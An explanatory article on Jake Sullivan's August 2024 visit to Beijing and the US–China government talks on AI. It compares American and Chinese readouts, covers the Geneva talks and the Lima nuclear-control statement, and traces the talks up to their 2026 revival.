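# Jake Sullivan's August 2024 visit to Beijing and the US–China talks on AI

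## How the United States and China came to hold talks on AI

Jake Sullivan, National Security Advisor to US President Joe Biden, visited Beijing from 27 to 29 August 2024 and met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, one of its top generals, Zhang Youxia, and President Xi Jinping. Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi* prints both governments' accounts of the talks with Wang. The Chinese account records an agreement to hold a second round of official talks on artificial intelligence, while the American account mentions only a discussion of AI safety and risk. The difference matters because the two governments had held official talks on AI only once before, in Geneva that May, and nearly two years passed before they agreed to a new round after a summit between Xi and President Donald Trump, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026).

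### The two officials and the two accounts

As National Security Advisor, Sullivan worked in the White House and coordinated the departments that handle foreign policy and defence. He did not run a department himself, and he had as much authority as the president chose to give him.

Wang was both foreign minister and director of the Office of the Foreign Affairs Commission of the Chinese Communist Party, which ranks above the ministry, as The Diplomat's *China, US Break Diplomatic Deadlock* (2023) notes. He also sat on the party's Politburo. The Diplomat describes Sullivan as his counterpart in the party job; as foreign minister, he dealt with the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken. Documents give him different titles because, of the two posts, he held only the party one when he first met Sullivan in May 2023. Xi reappointed him foreign minister that summer after abruptly removing Qin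 Gang, a change that Bloomberg's *White House's Sullivan, China's Wang Yi Met for Talks in Malta* mentions as recent news.

Most of what the public knows about their meetings comes from readouts, the summaries that governments publish after diplomatic meetings. Each side writes its own for its public and allies, usually without agreeing the text with the other side, and tends to record the points it made rather than those it heard. Officials do sometimes coordinate. After the first Sullivan–Wang meeting, both governments used the words "candid, substantive and constructive", and China added "in-depth". eNCA's *Top US, China officials meet for 'candid' talks* called the statements carefully choreographed.

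More often the two texts differ in what they leave out. After a meeting in Bangkok in January 2024, China reported an agreement to "further discuss the boundary between national security and economic activities", a diplomatic reference to the dispute over US technology restrictions. The White House left this out of its readout, which The Diplomat (2024) found "remarkably upbeat" by comparison. Yet a US official raised the dispute in a telephone briefing for reporters the same day. An omission from one government's readout is therefore weak evidence that something did not happen, and better evidence of what that government wanted to be held to.

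### Four meetings before Beijing

The August visit was the latest in a series of private meetings that American officials called a strategic channel and Chinese officials called "strategic communication". According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA official's briefing on U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's visit* (2024), Biden and Xi agreed to the series when they met in Bali in November 2022.

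Sullivan and Wang first met in Vienna on 10 and 11 May 2023. Their talks ended an unofficial pause in high-level contact that had lasted since the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon early that year (End, 2023). They met again in Malta on 16 and 17 September and worked towards a meeting of the two presidents. A US official quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Top US and China officials meet in Malta* (2023) saw "limited" early signs that the two militaries might start talking again. Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official Wang Yi meets U.S. Sullivan* (2023) listed new consultations on Asia-Pacific affairs, maritime affairs and foreign policy. Sullivan and Wang met again in Washington on 27 October, less than three weeks before the presidents' summit.

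The American readouts of those three meetings do not mention AI. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2023) covers Vienna, another White House text covers Malta, and the American Presidency Project's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2023) preserves the White House text on Washington. The officials may have discussed AI anyway, but the subject reached the public record through the presidents in November.

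Talks on AI first appeared in the official accounts of the Sullivan–Wang channel after the two men met in Bangkok on 26 and 27 January 2024, and the two governments described them differently. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Holds Meetings with U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024), the two sides agreed to hold the first meeting of an intergovernmental "dialogue mechanism" on AI that spring. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) says they discussed "next steps towards holding a U.S.-China dialogue on AI in the spring". The Chinese account therefore reported an agreement to begin a series of meetings, while the American one reported only a discussion about holding a single dialogue. The more definite Chinese wording proved accurate, since the meeting took place in May,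 and an American official had told reporters on a telephone briefing to expect it, without giving a date. The two governments' accounts differed in the same way again in August.

A few days before the Beijing trip, a senior official said in the White House's *Background Press Call on Administration Travel to China* (2024) that Sullivan and Wang "typically" spent 10 to 12 hours together over two days, discussing bilateral matters, global and regional issues, and Taiwan. Their Bangkok meeting fits that figure at 12 hours, but VOA put Vienna at a little more than eight. Washington took a single day, and the nine hours that US officials gave for that visit, in VOV World's *US, China agree to work toward an expected Biden-Xi summit* (2023), include Wang's talks with Blinken. China does not count Washington as part of the series, and its Foreign Ministry lists three earlier rounds where the White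 House lists four meetings.

The same American official played down the idea that such meetings should produce results. The official said that the relationship had changed since the days of "outcomes and deliverables", and that the purpose now was for each side to explain its intentions and clear up misperceptions before competition turned into conflict. By that standard, a promise to hold another round of AI talks was about as concrete a result as the meetings could be expected to produce.

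### What the presidents agreed at Woodside

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco, in what Chinese texts call the San Francisco meeting. American officials later said that three areas of work came out of it.

The presidents agreed to resume high-level military contact, restart two regular sets of defence and maritime talks, and have theater commanders, who lead each military's forces in one region, speak by telephone. They also set up a counternarcotics working group to deal with fentanyl, other synthetic drugs, and precursors, the chemicals traffickers use to make them, and they took up AI as a new item.

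Biden and Xi's agreement on AI amounts to about one sentence. In the White House text, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), both presidents saw a need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems" and make AI safer through talks between their governments. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists "China-U.S. government talks on AI" among areas for dialogue and cooperation, with no mention of risk or safety. Wang then briefed the press on more than 20 results of the summit. The ministry's *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes Reached* (2023) places the AI talks under "global governance", next to climate change, rather than under military and security matters.

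The two governments had agreed to hold talks but had not fully agreed on the subject. The American text limits it to the dangers of advanced systems, while the Chinese texts leave room for cooperation, the question of who should write global rules and, as it turned out, complaints about US policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the result a "modest deliverable" and noted that neither the form nor the substance of the talks was clear. Biden told reporters only that "we're gonna get our experts together" on risk and safety.

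Days before the summit, the *South China Morning Post*, citing unnamed sources, predicted a joint pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and out of the control of nuclear warheads, but the two countries made no such pledge. Experts interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* still thought nuclear command was the most likely subject of a first agreement, reasoning that hardly any government wants a machine deciding to launch nuclear weapons.

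At the summit, Xi also objected to US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. He told Biden that these controls, along with investment screening and sanctions, seriously hurt China's legitimate interests, and he called stifling China's technology a way to contain the country. Chinese officials repeated the objection at nearly every later meeting. In Bangkok, Wang complained that governments were "overstretching" the concept of security to hold back other countries' development.

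The American reply hardly changed either. The official quoted in the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Foreign Minister Wang* (2024) described the policy as "a small yard, high fence", meaning tight limits on a narrow band of the most advanced technologies with military uses, without general economic separation. In the South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield 'useful' discussions on Taiwan, other issues*, Sullivan added that China had long taken its own measures on explicit national security grounds. The Americans preferred to handle the dispute in economic channels, through the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, so they did not intend to use the AI talks to settle the AI issue that Chinese officials most wanted to discuss.

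The other two areas moved faster than AI. The countries' top military officers spoke by video on 21 December 2023, defence officials met at the Pentagon in January, and the drugs working group started on 30 January. Martina and Hunnicutt report in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that Blinken and Wang agreed to hold the AI talks when they met in Beijing in April 2024.

### Geneva, 14 May 2024

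The two governments announced the meeting in different terms. The White House said they would exchange views on how each understood and sought to address the risks of advanced AI. China's Foreign Ministry said the agenda would cover technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

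In the days before the Geneva talks, American officials tried to lower expectations. "We're not looking to develop a joint statement," one said in Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024). The talks would involve no technical collaboration or joint research, and US "technology protection policies" were not up for negotiation. The State Department had been pressing China and Russia to match an American declaration that only humans would decide on the use of nuclear weapons, but officials would not say whether the delegation would prioritize this. They did plan to complain about the Chinese military's use of AI. An official quoted in Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) compared the talks to those between Washington and Moscow on avoiding nuclear war during the Cold War, and expected the results to shape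 later rounds.

The American leads were Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the National Security Council (the White House staff that Sullivan headed), and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Their Chinese co-chair was Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, who is also on the Chinese delegation list for Woodside (American Presidency Project, 2023).

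The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning body), the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, and Wang's party office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry, although much of the outside hope for the talks concerned nuclear weapons. The Japan Times reported that about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, and that both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war set off by a computer.

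The two governments issued no joint statement. Each published its own account the next day, and the two accounts overlap very little. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" ("candid" usually means that the parties disagreed). It said the United States had stressed the need for safe, secure and trustworthy AI and had "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). It did not specify the misuse, and Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, note that the National Security Council's spokesperson did not elaborate.

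China's Foreign Ministry posted the Chinese readout on one of its social media accounts, and the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024) published it with a translation. It contains nothing about misuse. China had asked for the United Nations to lead in governing AI, which Keaten and Chan thought could sideline the United States. It had also taken a "stern stance" on US "restrictions and pressure" in the field. How harsh that wording sounds depends partly on the translation. In CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government's English site carries, the wording is a "solemn position" on "restrictions and repression". The two sides had little common ground. China reported that both saw risks as well as opportunities in AI and would carry out what the presidents had agreed.

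Neither government announced a date for another meeting. The White House affirmed the need for "open lines of communication" on AI risk. China continued to call the Geneva talks the "first meeting" of a dialogue, which implied there would be a second but did not commit China to one.

Commentators at the time mostly judged the first talks by the fact that they had taken place. China-US Focus (2024) reported that they produced no decisions or deliverables, as expected, and that both governments were content to have exchanged views. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, described the talks as a useful precedent and urged the two sides to discuss human control of nuclear weapons next. It also predicted that export controls would remain contentious in any future round and that a second Trump administration might suspend the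 talks.

Three months later, American and Chinese officials gave AI different prominence in their briefings before Sullivan's trip. The American official who briefed reporters on 23 August named AI safety and risk as one of the three Woodside subjects on the agenda. The Chinese Foreign Ministry official who briefed reporters on 25 August protested again about export controls and spoke of more than 20 channels of dialogue between the two countries. The ministry's published account of that briefing does not mention AI.

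## What each government said about the August 2024 meetings

At a White House briefing for reporters on 23 August, the official on the call gave clearer aims for military contact and drugs than for AI. The two governments had by then restored all the military channels on the presidents' list except the one between theater commanders, and the official said the Americans would "continue to press on that one". On drugs, the official wanted China to schedule more chemicals, as it had recently done with three fentanyl precursors, and to take further police action. The official expected the two presidents to want to keep discussing AI because the subject was moving fast, according to the White House transcript, but the White House had not publicly made a second round of AI talks a goal. When a reporter asked whether the trip had a specific deliverable beyond advancing the Woodside agreements, the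 official named none.

### Three days of meetings

Sullivan was the first US national security advisor to visit China since Susan Rice in 2016. Biden and Xi had discussed a visit by Sullivan at Woodside, and the trip was in return for Wang's visit to Washington in October 2023. The official on the background call said the White House had tried to arrange it earlier in 2024 but could not align Sullivan's and Wang's schedules, and asked reporters not to link the timing to the November US election.

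Sullivan met Wang on the first two days of his visit. They talked for a few hours and had a working dinner on Tuesday 27 August, then met again on Wednesday at a lakeside hotel on the edge of Beijing, Bloomberg's *Sullivan Meets With China's Top Diplomat to Steady Ties* (2024) reported. Yang Tao, the Foreign Ministry official who had co-chaired the Geneva talks, said the talks took six sessions and more than 11 hours, according to Xinhua's *Foreign Ministry says important step taken with Sullivan visit* (2024).

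On Thursday 29 August, Sullivan met General Zhang Youxia and then, in the afternoon, Xi at the Great Hall of the People. He said all his meetings lasted 14 hours in total. If he and Yang counted the same way, the meetings with Zhang and Xi took less than three hours combined, so any detailed exchange about AI probably took place with Wang.

General Zhang was a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi controls the armed forces. Sullivan told reporters that no US official had met a vice chairman of the commission in eight years, but the gap was about six. James Mattis, then US Defense Secretary, met General Xu Qiliang, who held the same post, in Beijing in June 2018. Both governments publicized that meeting at the time, in DoD News' *Mattis, Chinese Central Military Committee Official Meet in Beijing* (2018) and Xinhua's *Senior military official meets with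 US Secretary of Defense* (2018). Semafor's *Xi Jinping meets Jake Sullivan* also gave 2018 as the date of the last such meeting. Rice's trip was eight years earlier, so Sullivan may have mixed up the two gaps. He was the first senior Biden administration official to meet China's top-ranked general, as Lim (2024) noted in *Top Biden official meets President Xi in China visit* for Singapore's Straits Times.

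### Two accounts of the talks with Wang

The White House readout of the Wang talks is about half the length of the Chinese one, *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published late on 28 August. The two readouts compare as follows on five subjects.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
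| AI | The two sides discussed "progress and next steps" on the Woodside commitments, including "AI safety and risk". No mention of a second round. | The two sides agreed on a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time". |
| Theater commanders' call | The two sides planned a telephone call "in the near future". | The two sides agreed on a video call between theater leaders. |
| Drugs | The two sides discussed next steps to reduce the flow of illicit synthetic drugs. | The two sides agreed to continue cooperation on drug control. |
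| Technology restrictions | The United States will keep acting to stop others using its advanced technology against its security, "without unduly limiting trade or investment". | Wang urged the United States to end its "suppression" of China in trade and technology, and wanted clear limits on security claims in economic matters. |
| Taiwan | Sullivan stressed peace and stability across the Taiwan Strait. | Wang said that Taiwan belongs to China, and that the United States should stop arming it and support peaceful reunification. |

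Each government mostly stated its own position on Taiwan and technology. Their accounts of the discussions on drugs were consistent, but the Americans were more definite than the Chinese about the commanders' call and less definite about the AI talks.

The American text does not contradict the Chinese report of an agreement on AI, since "next steps" could easily include another round of talks. But after naming the three Woodside subjects together, the White House added a sentence on military contact, which mentioned the commanders' call, and another on synthetic drugs, but nothing more on AI. It also used the same narrow description it had used since Woodside, "AI safety and risk", while the Chinese ministry wrote of talks on AI in general.

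The Chinese readout also attributes several assurances to Sullivan that the White House left out of its own. In it he agrees that the two countries should treat each other as equals, disclaims any intention of "decoupling" the two economies, and says the United States does not support independence for Taiwan. Other American statements from the same week bear out the last two. Sullivan told reporters on 29 August that his government's approach was "de-risking, not decoupling", and the official on the 23 August call had used the standard American line on Taiwanese independence. The ministry even kept the two governments' terms for their positions on Taiwan apart, with Wang demanding respect for the "one-China principle" and Sullivan affirming the "one-China policy". (The Chinese principle holds that Taiwan is part of China. The American policy stops short of endorsing that.)

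So the ministry seems to have chosen carefully from what Sullivan said rather than inventing statements. That gives some reason to believe its report of an agreement on AI as well, but a visitor's well-known policy is easier to summarize than a new understanding, because the two sides may disagree in good faith about how firm the understanding was.

China's Foreign Ministry evidently wanted people to know that the AI talks would continue and that the Americans had agreed to this. The White House wanted credit for keeping AI under discussion, but its written statement did not commit it to another meeting. Neither government's statement establishes what Sullivan and Wang said to each other about AI, who proposed a second round, or whether anyone suggested a date.

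Journalists and newsletter writers soon obscured the difference between the two governments' statements. The newsletter Geopolitechs announced the second round of AI talks in its headline, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), and correctly named the Chinese press release as its source. *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation* (Lim, 2024) combined both governments' statements into a single account of what they had agreed. A reader of that report would reasonably have supposed that both governments had announced another round of AI talks.

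### "At an appropriate time"

The Chinese text gives no date for the second round, and its official English translation is ambiguous about what "at an appropriate time" applies to. The phrase ends a sentence that lists the commanders' video call and then, after a comma, the AI talks, so it could apply to both or only to the AI talks. If it applies only to the AI talks, China promised the call outright but made a much weaker promise about the talks.

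Two Chinese state media reports place the phrase "to be held at an appropriate time" differently. Xinhua's *China-U.S. strategic communication held in Beijing, seeing candid, substantive, constructive discussions* (2024) puts it after the AI round, while *US, China vow more collaboration*, a China Daily report by Zhang (2024), attaches it to the commanders' call.

Unofficial translations point towards the broader reading. Pekingnology writes that the two sides agreed "to hold" both the call and the second round, with the time phrase at the end of the clause. Geopolitechs puts the timing first, so that the two sides agree to "arrange timely" calls and the second round of talks. The clearest evidence comes from Yang's briefing on 29 August. In Xinhua's English text, the two sides agreed "to hold in due course" a commanders' video call and the second round of AI talks. Because the time phrase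 comes before both items, it most naturally applies to both. Chinese normally puts an adverb of time before the verb, where it covers everything the verb applies to. A translator who moves it to the end of an English sentence can easily create an ambiguity that a Chinese reader would not see.

The phrase therefore very probably applies to both the call and the AI talks. China presented the two together, as agreed but without dates. It is therefore more striking that the White House announced the call in two readouts but did not mention the second round of AI talks in any.

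The phrase "appropriate time" was also less specific than China's wording in January, when the Foreign Ministry said the first AI meeting would be in the spring. In August the ministry named no season and left the time for both governments to agree on later, so either could postpone the talks indefinitely without breaking its word.

### The meetings with General Zhang and Xi

The American account of the meeting with General Zhang does not mention AI, though the meeting might have seemed a natural place to raise its military uses. According to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Vice Chairman* (2024), the two men noted ten months of progress in regular military contact and planned the commanders' call. Sullivan also raised Taiwan, the South China Sea, Chinese support for Russia's arms industry, the war in Gaza, and the need to avoid "miscalculation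 and escalation in cyber space". Of these topics, cyber operations are the closest to AI. When Sullivan described the meeting to reporters that evening, he again mentioned Taiwan, the South China Sea and cyber issues.

Reports of the Chinese account also lead with other matters. *Zhang Youxia stresses China-US military stability in meeting with Sullivan* (Liu, 2024) opens with General Zhang's call for stability in military and security affairs. *China urges US for pragmatic China policy in talks with Sullivan* (Jiang, 2024), which draws on the defence ministry's release, begins with his praise for the course that Biden and Xi had set at their summit and in a telephone call that April. China used its sharpest words on Taiwan, calling the island's independence "incompatible with peace" and an "insurmountable red line", as quoted in *US, China rebuild military contacts even as China warns on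 Taiwan* (Radio Free Asia, 2024).

In the public accounts, AI remained a matter for diplomats and White House staff, as it had been in Geneva. Sullivan may have raised military uses of AI with the general privately, but if so, the White House chose not to announce it.

In the accounts of Sullivan's meeting with Xi, the White House said more about AI than China did, reversing the earlier pattern. The White House readout, a single short paragraph, again lists "AI safety and risk", along with drugs and military contact, as Woodside commitments that the two sides discussed carrying out further. The much longer text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024), mentions none of the three. It reports Sullivan as saying, in general terms, that the two sides had carried out what their presidents agreed and made progress.

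Most of the Chinese text sets out Xi's view of the relationship. He asked whether China and the United States were "rivals or partners" and told Sullivan that the Americans should treat China's development as an opportunity. The text then lists assurances from Sullivan that do not appear in the American readout, including that the United States did not seek a new Cold War or a change in China's system, and did not intend to use Taiwan as a tool to contain China.

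The omission of AI from the Chinese account of Xi's meeting with Sullivan does not mean that Xi was indifferent to the subject or that it never came up. Chinese accounts of the president's meetings with foreign officials tend to stick to general principles, and Yang described Xi's remarks to Sullivan as "strategic and overarching guidance". Wang handled the practical arrangements, which the ministry had published the evening before. The American readout of the Xi meeting repeats, almost word for word, the list of Woodside subjects from the readout of the Wang talks. It shows that AI was on the agenda with Xi, but not what either man said about it.

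### What Sullivan and Yang told reporters

Sullivan came closest to confirming the Chinese account at his press conference on the evening of 29 August. In his opening statement, he went through the Woodside commitments and included "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks", according to the White House transcript. This falls short of the Chinese account, because governments can work towards a meeting without having agreed to hold it. He was firmer about a call between the head of the US Indo-Pacific Command and the head of China's Southern Theater Command, saying "There will be a call" and describing this as a "very positive outcome" of the visit.

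A reporter from The Paper, a Chinese news outlet, then asked what American diplomacy towards China would focus on until Biden left office in January, and what specific achievements the administration hoped for. Sullivan first spoke of keeping the relationship stable. The specific goals he named were further progress against synthetic drugs and deeper communication between the two militaries, which he wanted to pass on to Biden's successor. He then listed Taiwan, the South China Sea and Chinese support for Russia's arms industry as risks to manage, and did not mention AI in his answer.

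Sullivan's omission of AI may mean little, since his answer was unscripted, he had mentioned the AI talks only minutes before, and he told the reporter that there were "other issues as well". But the answer matches the background call of 23 August, in which an official gave specific next steps for drugs and military contact but not for AI. The administration had less than five months left and a short list of things it hoped to finish, and neither official included a second round of AI talks. None of the thirteen reporters who asked questions in Beijing raised the AI talks, although the Chinese ministry had announced the second round the night before.

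Sullivan and his hosts had begun planning a phone call between Biden and Xi for the coming weeks. He thought it would be "only natural" for the presidents to meet if both attended that autumn's annual summits of Pacific Rim economies (APEC) and large economies (G20). The official on the background call had expected AI to remain a subject for the two leaders, so the administration may have been looking to them, more than to another delegation meeting, to advance the AI talks.

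Yang briefed the press the same evening. He repeated that the two sides had agreed to a second round, and listed it among a "number of specific matters" that he called "new outcomes" of the visit. His statement carries some weight because he had led the Chinese side in Geneva. He would have known whether the ministry was serious about another meeting, and might well have had to run it. He gave no date or agenda, and the published account of his answers to reporters' questions does not mention AI.

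Those answers do cover the dispute over technology, on which Sullivan and Yang gave opposing accounts. Sullivan told a CNBC reporter that he had defended the restrictions to the Chinese as the familiar "small yard, high fence". He had also complained that China's own economic security measures harmed Western companies and supply chains. The two sides had a "vigorous give-and-take", he said, and did not agree on parts of it. He declined to describe the Chinese position, except to say that it was the same in the room as in public, so the Chinese readout was probably a fair guide to the private conversation, at least on this subject.

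Yang said the small yard had "kept expanding and become limitless", and that "national security" had become a basket in which the Americans could put anything. He said China could not stay at the lower end of the world's industrial chain forever, and that attempts to hold back its technology would fail and hurt the United States as well.

Yang also listed four "red lines" that the United States must not cross: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political path and system, and its right to development. He warned that crossing them would "render the guardrails useless". American officials commonly used "guardrails" to mean contacts, such as the AI talks, that were meant to keep competition from turning into conflict. The fourth red line was closely related to the export controls, which Sullivan had just said would continue. Yang did not make the second round of AI talks conditional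 on any change to the controls. But because the agreement was only to meet "in due course", China could still decide later that the controls had made the time inappropriate.

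## What happened next to the AI talks, the military channels and drug cooperation

China had announced in a single sentence that the two countries had agreed to hold a theater commanders' call and a second round of AI talks, but it gave no date for either. The commanders spoke within two weeks of Sullivan's departure. The AI talks had not resumed when Biden left office in January 2025, and the two governments did not agree to restart official talks on AI until May 2026.

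### The commanders' call and other military contacts

Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of the US Indo-Pacific Command, and General Wu Yanan, head of China's Southern Theater Command, spoke by video on 10 September 2024 Beijing time (9 September in Hawaii, where Paparo has his headquarters). According to the American command, Paparo said that regular contact between senior officers lowers the risk of miscalculation. He also complained of unsafe encounters between Chinese forces and US allies, and urged the Chinese military to reconsider its tactics in the South China Sea. China's defence ministry reported only that the two men had exchanged views in depth on issues of common concern. With that call, the two militaries had restored every channel that Biden and Xi listed at Woodside.

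In November 2024, a senior American official described other contacts while briefing reporters on Biden's last meeting with Xi (White House, 2024). The official said that a working group on crisis communications had met in late October and that officers had held maritime safety talks earlier in November. Each government had also notified the other before its intercontinental ballistic missile launches, which the official called a first. Such notice reduces the risk that one side will mistake a test for an attack. The official did not present any of these contacts as a result of Sullivan's visit, and the two meetings belonged to regular series that the presidents had agreed to revive or create before the visit.

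At least one of these channels, the crisis communications group, outlasted the Biden administration and met again in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) said that Cynthia Carras, its principal director for China, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei and that they discussed extra channels for managing a crisis (Newsroom America, *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, 2026). China's defence ministry counted this as the group's fourth meeting and said that the two sides had discussed how to carry out what their presidents had agreed (Global Times, *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*, 2026). Neither government announced a specific new measure or mentioned AI.

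### Drug control

In early August 2024, before Sullivan's visit, China announced that it would schedule three fentanyl precursors (4-AP, 1-boc-4-AP and norfentanyl) from 1 September. American officials praised the step that month. The controls took effect three days after Sullivan left Beijing, but they were not a result of his trip.

The official who briefed reporters in November 2024 said that in the year since cooperation resumed, China had scheduled more than 55 synthetic drugs and precursors, shut down dozens of online platforms and shops, and arrested hundreds of people in the illicit chemical trade. In the previous month, Chinese police had arrested two groups of people whom American prosecutors had indicted, and the two governments had made what the official called "joint but separate" announcements. These arrests are the best evidence on the list of progress after the August visit,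 because the official said when they happened.

These figures come from one government, whose administration was about to leave office and wanted to show that its approach had worked. The official did not say how many of the 55 substances China had scheduled after August. The number of scheduled substances also does not measure how much of any precursor stopped reaching traffickers, since chemists can switch to a compound that is still legal. The official said that Chinese action had contributed to a fall in American overdose deaths, but did not estimate how much.

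Both governments wanted the cooperation to continue. Biden welcomed the measures and asked for more, according to the American readout of the Lima meeting. American officials were still asking in September 2026, when the White House's list of results from another summit included a request that China restrict fentanyl precursors, as The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reported.

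### No second round under Biden

The November 2024 briefing is also good evidence that no second round of AI talks had taken place by then, since an administration listing its achievements would have had good reason to mention one. The official covered each of the Woodside subjects, giving dates for the military meetings and numbers for drugs. On AI, the official said only that the two sides had recognized the new risks of the most advanced models and had "begun to have difficult but productive conversations".

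A reporter then asked the official which one or two things Biden most wanted from his last meeting with Xi. The official hoped to keep the channels working, "law enforcement and mil-mil [military-to-military] in particular." Sullivan had named the same two priorities when a reporter asked about his goals in Beijing.

The two governments held no round of AI talks in Biden's last two months. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, published in the newsletter Geopolitechs in May 2026, described the May 2024 Geneva meeting as "still the only one so far". It also noted that the United States gathered a network of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco a few months after Geneva and did not invite China.

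The official did claim one concrete result for the AI talks, saying they had "paved the way" for each country to co-sponsor the other's AI resolution in the United Nations General Assembly. But the dates do not fit this account well. The Assembly adopted the American resolution, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 21 March 2024, almost two months before the Geneva talks. The private meetings between Sullivan and Wang, or preparations for Geneva, may have contributed to China's support for it, but the talks themselves could not have. The Chinese resolution, on helping developing countries build up their use of AI, passed on 1 July, so the Geneva talks could have helped there.

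Both votes came before Sullivan's August visit, so they were not results of it. The resolutions were also fairly easy to support. Neither is legally binding, each had more than a hundred co-sponsors, and the Assembly adopted both with no votes against.

### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, during the APEC summit. The official on the background call said the two governments had been working towards the meeting since Sullivan's visit in August. The White House (2024) readout from Lima dates the presidents' previous conversation to 2 April, so the telephone call that Sullivan and his hosts had begun to plan apparently never happened.

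According to that readout, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed on the need to weigh the risks of military AI and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's account of the meeting included the commitment on nuclear weapons, so the two governments' public accounts matched on the main point, unlike in August.

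The rest of the American paragraph on AI was also closer to China's language than earlier American texts were. The White House kept its usual wording on risk and safety but added "international cooperation" and promoting "AI for good for all", a phrase that Chinese officials also use. This suggests that the two governments negotiated the wording.

Sullivan told reporters the same day that the statement was the first of its kind between the two countries and "an important step forward" on AI safety and risk, according to the White House transcript. He described a longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might fail to agree on "basically anything in those spaces", but he did not believe that anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to a machine. He presented the statement as a basic principle that later work could build on.

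He was careful not to promise that work. When a reporter asked whether "nuclear risk reduction" meant arms control, he distinguished limits on weapons from the wider practice of avoiding mistakes, and added, "I'm not projecting that there will be further steps." China would decide whether to take any. Asked whether he had any assurance that Trump, who had just won the presidential election, would carry out the agreement, he replied, "No, obviously not."

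The statement publicly committed both presidents to a principle and little else. The American text does not define human control, which could mean anything from a person choosing each target to a person approving a machine's recommendation in the last few seconds. It also provides no way to check whether either country complies and sets no date for further talks. Sullivan did not mention a second round of the Geneva dialogue when he answered questions about the statement.

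Even so, this was the pledge that unnamed sources had wrongly predicted for Woodside a year earlier. One reporter in Lima pointed out that China had recently refused to join a declaration on the same subject at a conference in Seoul, and asked whether its position had changed. Sullivan would not speak for China, but he told another reporter, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." The most definite joint statement on AI of Biden's presidency came from a meeting between the presidents, and the delegations that had gone to Geneva had not met again.

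### From 2025 to the May 2026 summit

Some people expected Trump to revive the AI talks when he returned to office in January 2025. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, his administration showed little interest, and for most of the following year American and Chinese officials' discussions of AI were about chip exports and access to computing power. Scholars, companies and former officials kept meeting in unofficial "Track II" talks, some of which the newsletter's author attended. These talks kept specialists in contact, but neither government was responsible for what participants said.

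Official interest returned in the spring of 2026. On 24 April a US Treasury official told the media that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing the next month. According to Geopolitechs, the Wall Street Journal then reported that the two governments were considering regular talks on AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and attacks by groups using powerful open-source tools. The newspaper said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would probably lead the American side. Asked about this on 7 May, China's Foreign Ministry said it had no information to give.

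After the summit, China was again the first to announce an agreement. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement when the newsletter Geopolitechs published *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, so the public record looked much as it had in August 2024.

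This time, though, a senior American official confirmed the plan himself. Bessent told CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol on good practice to keep the strongest models away from non-state groups. Trump was less committed, telling Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails and that he wanted some, but that it was "a little hard" to agree on them while the countries were competing.

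### The September 2026 talks

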